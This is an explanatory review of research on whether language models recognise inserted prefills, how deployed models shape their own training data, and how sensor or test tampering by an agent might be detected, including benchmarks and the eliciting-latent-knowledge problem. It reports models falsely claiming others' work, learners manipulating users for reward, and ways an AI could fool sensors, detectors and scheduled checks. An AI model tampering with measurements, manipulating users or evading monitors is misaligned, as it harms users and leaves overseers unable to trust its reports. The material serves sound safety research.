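This may help explain why Bai and colleagues found so little recognition. Their models saw texts without the requests that had produced them, and surprise seems to be a poor guide to authorship without that context. Ardoin and colleagues don't show that the model recognises itself. Their comparison texts were all written by humans, so the classifier may have learned to spot AI writing in general. The answers also came from the researchers' classifier rather than from the model.

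### Noticing a prefill and resisting it

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise their own replies within a conversation. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the option the model had not chosen, placing it at the start of the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply, or as a complete earlier reply, and asked the model whether it had written all of the assistant's text.

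They scored the answers by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P("me" | own text) + P("not me" | inserted text)]

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on their position, and none of its own text. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 55 to 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a model that always gives the same answer. In this test, a flag reliably identified inserted text, but the absence of a flag was only weak evidence that the model had written the text itself. Four of the eight models tested flagged almost nothing.

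Opus 4.5 did much better when Wang and colleagues let it reason before answering. Its balanced accuracy reached 96 per cent for text inserted into its reasoning. But when it flagged these insertions, it nearly always cited an odd structure, mainly a visible reasoning label that it rarely uses for casual questions. Models also partly infer a text's source from its style.

Wang and colleagues separately recorded whether the model resisted the inserted text by returning to its usual preference. For Opus 4.5, the two measures often differed.

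| Where the text was inserted | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Resisting inserted text is weak evidence of recognition, because a model with a stable preference may return to it whoever wrote the previous sentence. When the text was inserted into its reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted 49 per cent of the time on harmless questions and 87 per cent of the time on questions about ethics and its own values, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67 to 53 per cent. It rejected the inserted view but often described it as its own mistake, for example as "overthinking". A test that measured only whether the model changed course would miss this over-attribution.

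### Claiming the successes

Longer transcripts contain more clues, many of which have little to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues had six models repair software, hold ordinary chats and do everyday agent tasks, then showed each model its own transcripts and those of other models. The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the models on the simplest form of the question.

| Model | Software repairs | Chats | Everyday agent tasks |
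|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 52% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 50% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 50% | 53% |

A general ability to recognise one's own work should not vary this much between tasks. Scores also varied with the question. Opus 4.6's score on software repairs rose from 54 to 86 per cent when the question included an explanation of prefills and a list of signs to look for. When the question did not mention insertion, most scores were close to chance.

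Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and claimed to "remember the whole thinking process". This resembles the self-serving bias in people. Opus 4.6 instead denied making nearly every repair, including most of its own successful ones.

The test software introduced another false clue. When it reloaded saved transcripts by GPT-5.2, it added tags that the normal viewer did not show. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing them shifted its answers on chats by 24 percentage points.

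Wang and colleagues also showed models transcripts of an AI agent doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "not me" to 88 per cent of them, but a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100 per cent. The test included no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written itself, so nobody knows how often it would have answered "not me" to its own misconduct.

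To remove differences between tasks, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, sometimes with one assistant message replaced by another model's. Opus 4.6 did best, and would rate a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80 per cent of the time. However, the conversations came from public datasets, and the models were asked whether one message had the same source as the others. A model can answer that by noticing a change of author, without recognising any text as its own. When simply asked to continue the conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

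### How models mark a message as theirs

In ordinary use, the software around a model labels each message as coming from the assistant, the user or the system, which gives the developer's instructions, so the model doesn't have to work out authorship from the words alone. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how 25 downloadable models process these labels by placing the same text under each one and comparing the resulting activations.

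In 13 models, the assistant version stood apart from the other two, a difference Li and colleagues call a self-index. When they asked the models who had written the message, seven said "you" clearly more often for the assistant version. All seven were among the 13 with a self-index. If the two results were unrelated, this would happen about 4 times in 1,000. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others.

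Li and colleagues then edited the self-index in six of the models. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which the activations for the assistant and user versions differed most. Copying the user version's values along these directions into the assistant version reduced claims of authorship to 7 per cent or less. Copying the assistant version's values into the user version made every model claim to have written some user messages, although the effect varied widely in size. The edited models could still multiply two numbers and report the last number in the message, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

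The self-index also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, one message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model should reply "Go ahead" and wait for a guess if the message had the assistant's label, or make a guess if it had the user's. Five of the edited set-ups (each one model with or without written reasoning) passed a preliminary check that they could play. In these, the edits changed which role the model took, and only in the direction that Li and colleagues had predicted.

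The researchers compare the self-index to the corollary discharge of a singing cricket, because both mark something as the agent's own. But the cricket's signal comes from the motor system that produces the song, while the self-index depends on a label that other software supplies. The researchers wrote the texts in this experiment, so a model that answers "you" has read the label correctly but identified the wrong author. The label can't distinguish a prefill from a genuine reply, because both carry it.

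The result can also depend on small details of format. Qwen3.8-27B's software normally puts an empty reasoning block before each of the model's earlier replies. When Li and colleagues left this block out, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. Two OpenAI models kept most of their recognition in a similar test.

General ability does not explain which models have a self-index. Having one was unrelated to a model's score on a test of graduate-level science. Two earlier Qwen models lacked one despite having the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B. Li and colleagues suspect that the self-index comes from training models as agents, which must distinguish their own actions from tool results, but they have not yet compared models before and after such training.

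### A procedure for testing a model

A useful test has to rule out these other explanations one at a time.

1. **Match the texts.** Give the tested model and several others the same requests, with the same tools and limits on length. Include a close relative of the tested model. Put each reply in the assistant's turn after the request that produced it, so that the label is the same and the model has the context it needs. Also show some of the model's own replies under the user's label, to see whether it is only reading labels.

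2. **Control for style.** Have a separate model reword all the replies under the same instructions, and repeat the test. If accuracy falls to chance, the original result depended on wording. The fall can't show whether the tested model had used a general sense of style or a match with the exact words it expected.

3. **Control for success.** Suppose a model claims every success and disowns every failure. If its own attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time and the others' succeed 30 per cent of the time, it will claim 80 per cent of its own work and disown 70 per cent of theirs. Its balanced accuracy will be 75 per cent, although it recognises nothing. With equal numbers of successes and failures from each author, it would score 50 per cent.

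4. **Ask in several ways.** Use one question that doesn't mention insertion, one that does, and one that allows the model to reason first. In separate runs, just ask it to continue. Record what it says when asked, what it mentions unprompted, and whether it changes course. Report the error rates for its own and foreign text separately. If it disowns none of 100 genuine replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

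5. **Use agentic transcripts.** G. and Lindsey point out that their tests did not cover long tasks in which a model's own words alternate with files and the output of tools. Start with complete transcripts by the tested model, replace single turns with matched foreign ones, and ask about each turn. Before running the test, check the exact text that reaches the model for hidden tags and other traces of the replacement.

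## Separating a deployed model's influence on its data from outside drift

A deployed model influences the people it makes predictions about, but their records don't label that influence the way messages in a conversation are labeled by sender. Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make the applicant more likely to default. If the applicant defaults, the bank's next model trains on a record that seems to confirm the rating but doesn't show how much of the risk came from the interest rate.

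*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and calls predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are about. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction they come from D(θ), where θ stands for the deployed model's parameters. Deploying θ is an intervention, and D(θ) describes the data that result from it.

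Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times gives the same distribution of data, which rules out recessions, changes in fashion and all other outside drift. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends their framework to data that change both in response to the model and for outside reasons.

### A stable model and a better-scoring one

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their framework with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a video site. Suppose the site predicts how likely each user is to watch a football clip. Without the site's influence, 70 per cent of football fans and 30 per cent of other users would watch it. The site displays the clip more prominently to users with higher predictions, so the share who watch rises by 2 points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50 per cent, and falls by 2 for every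 10 points below.

A model trained on old records predicts that 70 per cent of fans will watch. When the prediction is t points above 50, 70 + 0.2t per cent of fans watch, so this prediction results in 74 per cent watching. The site retrains the model, which now predicts 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent watch. Repeated retraining settles where the prediction equals the result, which happens when 50 + t = 70 + 0.2t. This gives t = 25 and a prediction of 75 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would not change it.

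The stable model does not have the lowest error. If the model predicts p and a share q of fans watch, the average squared error is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term shrinks as q moves away from one half, because the outcome becomes more predictable. A model can therefore gain by exaggerating if doing so influences people enough.

| Model | Prediction for fans | Fans who watch | Average squared error |
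|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old records | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable under retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best given its own influence | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The best-scoring model is wrong by almost 7 points, while the stable one is exactly right. For users who aren't fans, the best-scoring model exaggerates in the other direction. Changing the scoring rule doesn't reliably help. A strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score only to an honest forecast if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, for every such rule, an honest forecast doesn't score best in some cases where forecasts affect the outcome.

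Stability can be undesirable too. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) describe a patient whose risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, a score of 30 per cent may lead to partial treatment that leaves the risk at 30 per cent. The score is then accurate and stable, but the patient gets too little treatment. The 2023 review *Performative Prediction* likens stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

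Retraining also can't show why the data changed. If the share of fans who watch rises from 70 to 74 per cent, the cause may be the site's own display or a World Cup. To find out, the site needs to compare groups of users who experience the same events but get different treatment from the model.

### Holding out a random group

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so fewer of them fall ill. A new score fitted to these women's records would underestimate their risk, and doctors relying on it might withhold aspirin from similar women. The proposed remedy is to give a random group the usual care without a score, and to fit the next score to that group alone.

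Comparing the held-out group with the rest also separates outside drift from the model's influence. Suppose 24 in 1,000 pregnancies led to pre-eclampsia before doctors used the score. If the rate is later 30 per 1,000 in the held-out group and 25 among the rest, outside drift has added 6 cases per 1,000 and using the score has prevented 5.

A small held-out group makes the next score inaccurate, and a large one leaves many women without the benefit of the current score. For a population of 5 million with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best size at 10,271, or about 2.6 per cent of the pregnancies. They relied partly on synthetic data, so the figure is only a rough guide. They argue that holding people out is often the ethical choice, because otherwise errors in the score affect everyone. The women in the group still miss the benefit of the current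 score for the sake of later patients.

Companies can withhold updates from some users instead of withholding the whole model. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. A random control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other group received every improvement Netflix released. New shows and holidays affected both groups alike.

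The updates reduced the concentration of recommendations on a few titles by 5.7 per cent and the concentration of viewing by 1.2 per cent. Viewing time rose by 0.37 per cent. The extra recommendations went mostly to moderately popular titles. All the authors worked at Netflix, but random assignment and a large sample make the comparison strong.

However, the Netflix experiment measures only the effect of about two months of updates. Both groups had a recommender, so comparing them cannot detect any influence that the old and new versions shared, such as an equal narrowing of what people watch. This matters because *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found in simulations that the variety of what each person consumes falls steadily as a recommender keeps learning from its own effects.

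Groups can also influence each other through shared training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a test in which one group's recommender promotes recent videos. The control group's recommender also trains on the data that group's users produce about those videos, which biases the measured difference between the groups. Developers can prevent this by training each recommender only on its own group's data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), which found signs of the problem in a recommender with millions of users, notes that each recommender then learns from less data, so the results are noisier.

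### Varying the model across groups

A platform can also change its recommender for some users, then undo the change and see which effects persist. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random 10 per cent of users, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one.

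Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent in the treated group and total use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for weeks after the platform removed the boost, though only about 18 per cent of the treated group and 2 per cent of the control group had received a reminder.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting rise to the recommender's learning. The recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users, so it had little chance to learn that those users liked them. The reminders supplied the missing data, and the recommender then recommended more celebrity videos.

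Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the rise, but it can't by itself show whether the recommender had learned something or the users had changed. Luo and colleagues rely on shifts in the kinds of videos recommended to support their explanation. Another group that saw the reminders but whose recommender did not learn from them would have tested that explanation more directly.

### Looking for drift that follows the predictions

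Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm when the data change, whatever the cause. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, designed one that responds only to changes caused by predictions. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the cases into groups by one feature, such as income. Assign every case in a group the same prediction, and swap the groups' predictions at regular intervals (every 1,000 cases in most of the tests).
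2. For each interval, measure whether cases that received the correct prediction became more or less common, and do the same for cases that received the wrong one.
3. Test whether the two sets of changes differ.

For example, if a lender's approvals encourage similar people to apply, applications from a group should increase while the lender approves its members and stop increasing after the swap. Changes caused by a recession wouldn't normally follow the lender's schedule.

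The researchers added feedback to two datasets, one about drinking water and one about loans, and ran simulations of 100,000 cases each. The method found all but the weakest influence. Sudden outside changes caused few false alarms, but when they came faster than the swaps, the method missed real influence much more often. Across all experiments, the false-alarm rate reached as high as 20 per cent, much more than the test's 1 per cent threshold would suggest. The method failed completely on credit-card fraud data, where only 0.17 per cent of cases were fraudulent.

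DDM, a standard detector that flags rising errors, missed the model's influence in every test. In these simulations people came to fit the predictions, so errors could fall while the drift continued. Once a model has reached a stable state, the data stop changing and there is no drift left to detect.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a simpler test to run before deployment. They assign predictions at random, act on them, and compare the outcomes. Randomness is essential because a good model gives different predictions to people who already differ, so their outcomes would differ even if the predictions had no effect. If q₀ and q₁ are the shares with a given outcome under the two predictions, the number of people needed in each group is about

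N = 3.84 × [2(q₀ + q₁) − (q₀ + q₁)²] / [2(q₀ − q₁)²]

N is about 970 for a rise from 70 to 74 per cent, and about 16,000 for a rise from 70 to 71. But with only N people per group, the expected result just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect of that size about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes roughly twice as many people.

They tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 per cent of samples of 100,000 from the men's data. Position on the page was also only a substitute for a prediction, so the experiment evaluated the statistical method more than a deployed model.

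Both methods require giving some people deliberately wrong predictions. That may be acceptable for video clips, but much less so for loans or medical care.

### Learners that make their own task easier

So far the influence has been a by-product, but a learner might also learn to change people because that improves its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when this happens. In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for the second number made the first one exactly zero in the next round, so the learner could accept a larger error now to get an easier task later.

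Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour, because it reduces only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to guess high. A learner that happened to guess high had an easier task by the time the learners were compared, so its copies spread, even though the definition of error stayed the same.

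In another test, a learner chose in each round whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the next round's reward by one point. The researchers set the learner to value only the current reward, so it should never have cooperated. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, without any population-based training. The learner tended to repeat its previous action, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the round before, and it attributed the point earned by the earlier action to the new one. The previous action was a confounder, as the hour of the day was for the lamp robot.

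Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. This extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit their influence on users.

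As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from its changes went to another learner. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Later simulations found similar behaviour in learners that plan ahead or learn from users' approval. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences. Without the penalty, a recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences users had under its influence, but −0.08 by their original ones. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on simulated users' feedback. The models could learn to recognise the few users who rewarded harmful manipulation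 and manipulate only them, so a test on typical users might miss the manipulation.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training a recommender as if its actions had no effect on users' preferences. This removes the incentive to change those preferences, though the recommender may still change them as a side effect. The method requires a causal model of how preferences develop, because experiments can't identify the necessary quantities beyond a single step.

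These studies all used simulations designed to make influence possible. They show that a learner can come to exploit that possibility, but not how often deployed systems do. The sleep campaign is evidence from a real platform, but the recommender apparently learned what users already liked, and nothing shows that it learned to change their preferences.

### Whether to tell the model

Once developers have measured a model's influence, they have to decide whether to let the model use the measurement. The video site's first model, which doesn't have it, predicts 70 per cent when 74 per cent will watch. If the model had the measurement, it could predict 75 per cent straight away and be right. It could also use the measurement to find that predicting 83 per cent scores better. Small changes in display can considerably change what people do. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an estimate that moving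 a search advertisement from the second position to the first raises clicks by 21 per cent.

Developers could require the model to choose a forecast that comes true instead of the one with the lowest error. For the video clip, only a forecast of 75 per cent meets this requirement. But a forecast of a bank run may cause one, while a forecast of calm may prevent it. If so, both forecasts would be accurate, and the model's choice between them would determine whether the run happens.

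Training only on a held-out group avoids this incentive, because the model can't improve its measured accuracy by influencing people whose data it never learns from. But the model then predicts what would happen if it were not used. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin needs that prediction, whereas a hospital planning next year's beds needs to know how many women will fall ill while the risk score is in use.

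## Telling a changed world from a changed sensor

A held-out group shows how much a model has changed the data, but not whether it changed people's lives or only their records. Suppose the risk score for pre-eclampsia also leads doctors to test high-scoring women more often. The hospital would then record more cases even if no more women fell ill, and a comparison with the held-out group would correctly show that the score caused the extra recorded cases.

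The robot's lamp and torch each raise the sensor's reading from 40 to 70, but the lamp brightens the room while the torch only dazzles the sensor. The comparator's residual is zero in both cases, so it can't show whether the room is brighter.

The other methods for measuring an action's effect do no better, because they also measure what the action does to the reading. Subtracting the result of the null action gives 70 − 40 = 30 for the torch, the same as for the lamp. Tossing a coin to decide when to use the torch removes confounders, but the trials still show an effect of 30 because the reading does depend on the torch.

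A better forward model even removes a useful warning. The first time the robot uses its torch, the model might predict 40 when the sensor reads 70, and the residual of 30 would show that something unusual had happened. After a few trials the model predicts 70 and the residual disappears. An agent that tampers on purpose, perhaps because its reward depends on the reading, has usually predicted the result, so a comparator is least likely to flag deliberate tampering, the kind that matters most.

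### Why a blink doesn't look like a power cut

Animals face a mild form of this problem whenever they blink. *The perceptual consequences and neurophysiology of eye blinks* (Willett, Maenner and Mayo, 2023) reports that people blink about 15 times a minute. Each blink covers the pupil for 40 to 200 milliseconds and cuts the light entering the eye by a factor of roughly 100. People rarely notice their blinks, though they readily notice if the lights dim for 30 milliseconds.

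This is partly because vision becomes less sensitive around the time of a blink. Experimenters showed this by putting a bundle of optical fibres in people's mouths and shining light through the roof of the mouth onto the retina. The participants sat in a dark room wearing opaque goggles, so blinking did not change how much light reached the retina. Their sensitivity to changes in brightness still fell by up to a factor of five. It began to fall about 100 milliseconds before a voluntary blink and recovered about 200 milliseconds after the blink started.

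The drop in sensitivity begins before the eyelid moves, so feedback from the eyelid can't have started it. A signal from the motor system is the most likely cause, though nobody has yet traced it. Willett and colleagues consider the brainstem neurons that drive the eyelid muscles the best candidates for its source, partly because sensitivity also falls during reflex blinks, which don't need a decision by higher brain areas.

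Recordings from monkeys also suggest that the brain distinguishes a closed eye from a dark room. A blink suppressed some neurons in the primary visual cortex more than a darkening of the scene did, and a minority of neurons in later visual areas also responded differently to the two. However, the experimenters could not shine light on the retina during the monkeys' blinks, so small differences in the darkening might explain the result. Brain scans of people whose retinas were lit through the mouth avoided this problem but had another, because the participants blinked more than 130 times a minute. Later scans found increased activity in early visual areas after a blink.

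*Human intracranial recordings link suppressed transients rather than 'filling-in' to perceptual continuity* compares spontaneous blinks with brief gaps in a picture, using electrodes inside the skull. Early visual areas responded similarly to both. People noticed the gaps, and activity in higher areas surged when the picture returned after a gap but not after a blink. The brain may therefore distinguish the two events fairly late, after the early areas have registered both as darkness.

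People don't see the world jump when their eyes move rapidly. A motor signal contributes to this stability, since blocking it causes errors in locating targets. Vision also loses sensitivity from about 100 milliseconds before such a movement until 100 milliseconds after it. Willett and colleagues describe evidence that some of this loss starts in the retina, which responds less after the image sweeps across it and would need no motor signal to do so.

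A blink is an easy case because it always has the same effect on the eye, lasts a fraction of a second and follows the brain's own command. The brain's solution does make a real flicker of the lights harder to see during a blink. But anyone in doubt can look again with their eyes open, whereas the robot's sensor gives the same false reading for as long as the torch stays on.

### Giving the sensor its own place in the model

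A designer can let the robot's model represent the state of the sensor separately from the state of the room:

reading = room light + sensor offset

The lamp adds 30 to the room light, and the torch adds 30 to the offset. With the torch on, the model has a room light of 40 and an offset of 30, and the robot can use the room-light value to check whether the room is bright enough.

The robot can't learn this division from its readings, because a model in which the torch brightens the room by 30 and the offset stays at zero predicts every reading equally well. Someone has to tell the robot how the torch works, or it needs another source of information.

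A sensor state also helps with faults the robot didn't cause. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weather reporter whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". Once the AI learns of the jam, it should ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from its other measurements, or from how often it is windy in general.

With a sensor state in its model, the AI can also suspect the jam without being told. Suppose it is windy on 80 per cent of days, independently of the day before, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the gauge has already jammed. After one reading of "no wind", the probability of a jam is

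0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 21 per cent

After five such readings in a row, 0.2 becomes 0.2⁵ and the probability that the gauge is jammed rises to 99.4 per cent. The AI should then put the chance of wind that day at almost 80 per cent, although the gauge still shows none. The AI can detect the jam because a jammed gauge eventually produces readings that the weather would not, whereas a torch that adds a believable 30 units might never produce such readings.

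### A second sensor across the room

Suppose the designers put a second sensor on the far wall. It receives the same sunlight as the first and two-thirds as much lamplight, but the torch does not reach it.

| What happens | Change at the first sensor | Change at the second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp goes on | +30 | +20 |
| The torch goes on | +30 | 0 |
| Sunlight rises by 30 | +30 | +30 |
| The torch goes on and sunlight rises by 10 | +40 | +10 |
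| The torch goes on and a second torch adds 20 to the far sensor | +30 | +20 |

Comparing the two sensors now distinguishes the lamp from the torch, because the gap between their changes is 10 for the lamp and 30 for the torch. A designer could set an alarm to go off whenever the gap is above 20. If random noise gives each change a standard deviation of 4, the gap has a standard deviation of about 5.7, and the alarm is wrong about 4 per cent of the time, whether the source is the lamp or the torch. Averaging several readings would reduce the error rate.

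The residual is still zero in every row once the forward model has learned to predict both sensors. The alarm works because the designer knew that light in the room reaches both sensors and built this into the rule.

The last row shows the limit of this approach, because two torches produce the same readings as the lamp. A third sensor would reveal the torches until the robot found a way to light that sensor too. Extra sensors work well against independent accidents. If each of two sensors has a 1 per cent chance of failing, both fail together once in 10,000 times, or up to once in 100 if they share a power supply. These odds don't apply when an agent searches for whatever raises all the readings at once.

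In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) recommend using many independent sensors but would not rely on them. They argue that a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat the sensors, and that it would be dangerous to depend on installing new ones faster than an AI finds ways around them.

### Moving the sensor and checking it against a reference

The robot can also act on the sensor and check whether the reading responds as expected. If the torch points at the sensor from one side, turning the sensor away removes the torch's 30 units and the reading drops to 40. In an evenly lit room, turning the sensor barely changes how much of the lamp's light it receives, so the reading stays near 70.

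Arms inspectors face this problem when they use radiation detectors to check that a country is not secretly diverting or enriching nuclear material, because the country may have tampered with the detectors. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) proposes running a detector at many random combinations of settings and recording the gamma-ray spectrum it measures at each one. Together these spectra form a signature, and a later mismatch suggests tampering. The method detected the representative tampering attempts used to test it. The random settings probably help because anyone faking the output would have to produce the right response to settings they couldn't predict.

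*Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) extends this to two detectors of the same type, so that a signature from one can reveal tampering with the other. This is useful when inspectors never had access to the suspect detector before someone could have altered it. But two untampered detectors also differ slightly because of manufacture and wear, so the test must distinguish these differences from tampering.

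The second detector is a trusted reference, and the robot's designers could use one too. Suppose someone visits once a day with a handheld light meter. If the meter reads 40 in the room while the robot's sensor reads 70, the difference reveals the torch. The visits have to be unpredictable, or the robot could switch the torch off beforehand, and the meter has to be out of the robot's reach.

### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

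A language model that takes actions can tamper with several checks at once, for example by rewriting the tests its code has to pass. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for studying how to detect this. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements of whether an outcome happened, along with the true answer, which the detector never sees in training. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome happened and a fake positive if it didn't.

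The detector also gets a trusted set of simple examples, in which the measurements always match the truth. It has to learn from these and from a larger untrusted set, in which the fake positives aren't labeled. This setup is meant to resemble the situation of a developer who understands what an AI does early in training but can no longer follow it later.

Before looking for tampering, Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements in each task. The last column shows how often the model ranks a random positive measurement above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

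| Task | What the measurements check | How a fake positive can arise | Predicting single measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The shine, hardness and printed contents of a list in a computer program | The program removes the diamond, leaves a hard rock and rewrites the other checks | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | Whether an auditor finds that an AI has met a profit target | The AI in the story forges the bank's website and records | 0.92 |
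| Text properties | Whether a revised text contains joy, predictions and a film reference | Revisions made for other reasons add similar features | 0.84 |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | A program that doubles its first input passes as addition on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | 0.77 |

The most successful detector was trained to recognise failed tampering. In about 15 per cent of the untrusted diamond examples, some measurements were positive and others negative, which suggests that only some had been tampered with. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to separate these inconsistent examples from trusted ones. They then applied it to untrusted examples in which every measurement was positive. If successful and failed tampering produce similar activations, the probe should flag the successful cases too.

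They scored each detector by how often it would rank a random real positive above a random fake one. On the diamonds, this probe and three other new methods beat the two simple baselines, training on the trusted examples alone and training on the measurements. On the stories and the text properties, the probe did best or close to best. Some detectors trained on trusted examples scored well below 0.5 on the stories, which means they usually ranked fake positives above real ones. On function correctness, no new method beat the baselines.

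Roger and colleagues compared these results with a probe trained on the true answers, which shows roughly what is possible. It is unclear how close the methods came to this probe on the diamonds, because Roger and colleagues write in one place that none came close and in another that four did. A large gap remained for the text properties and the functions.

The examples were also easier to detect than real tampering, because they were fixed in advance and no AI was trying to evade the detector. An AI that learns to evade it might stop leaving inconsistent measurements. The researchers' post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, describes another weakness. If an AI hacks one of two cameras, the footage won't match, but the same evidence appears if a burglar tries to hack the cameras and the AI protects them. Using a detector that looks for traces of attempted tampering could therefore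 penalize the AI for guarding its sensors.

Later work has tried to detect unusual processing without knowing its cause in advance. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. Their detectors learned from correct answers to easy questions, then had to flag uses of the faulty rule on harder ones. When the detectors could also use unlabelled test examples, the best one had an average score of 0.94 for Mistral but 0.79 for Llama. Many of the Llama scores on tasks other than arithmetic were close to chance.

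Using more names also usually made detection harder. Detectors in the original version had probably learned to recognise a name instead of a change in the model's reasoning. The faulty rules involved no sensors, so these results bear on tampering only indirectly, but they show that a high score on one model and task is weak evidence of a high score on another.

### Getting a model to report what it has worked out

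Suppose the robot finds a plan that fools every sensor. Its model must somehow take the torches into account to predict the readings correctly, so it contains the information the designers need. They could ask it whether the room is bright. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to answer such questions honestly when nobody can check the answers.

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each of many complicated sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. That sequence may keep the diamond safe, or it may let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of one in front of the camera. The designers add a second output to the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They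 train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in complicated cases.

The training can produce two quite different reporters. A direct translator answers from the model's own picture of what is happening. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the sensor readings and the actions, and gives that answer. The robot's designers might ask whether the room has become brighter:

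| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on | Yes | Yes |
| The torch is on, in plain sight | No | No |
| Hidden torches fool every sensor and every person | No | Yes |

The training cases are all like the first two rows, so both reporters get full marks. If the labelers get a case wrong, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistake.

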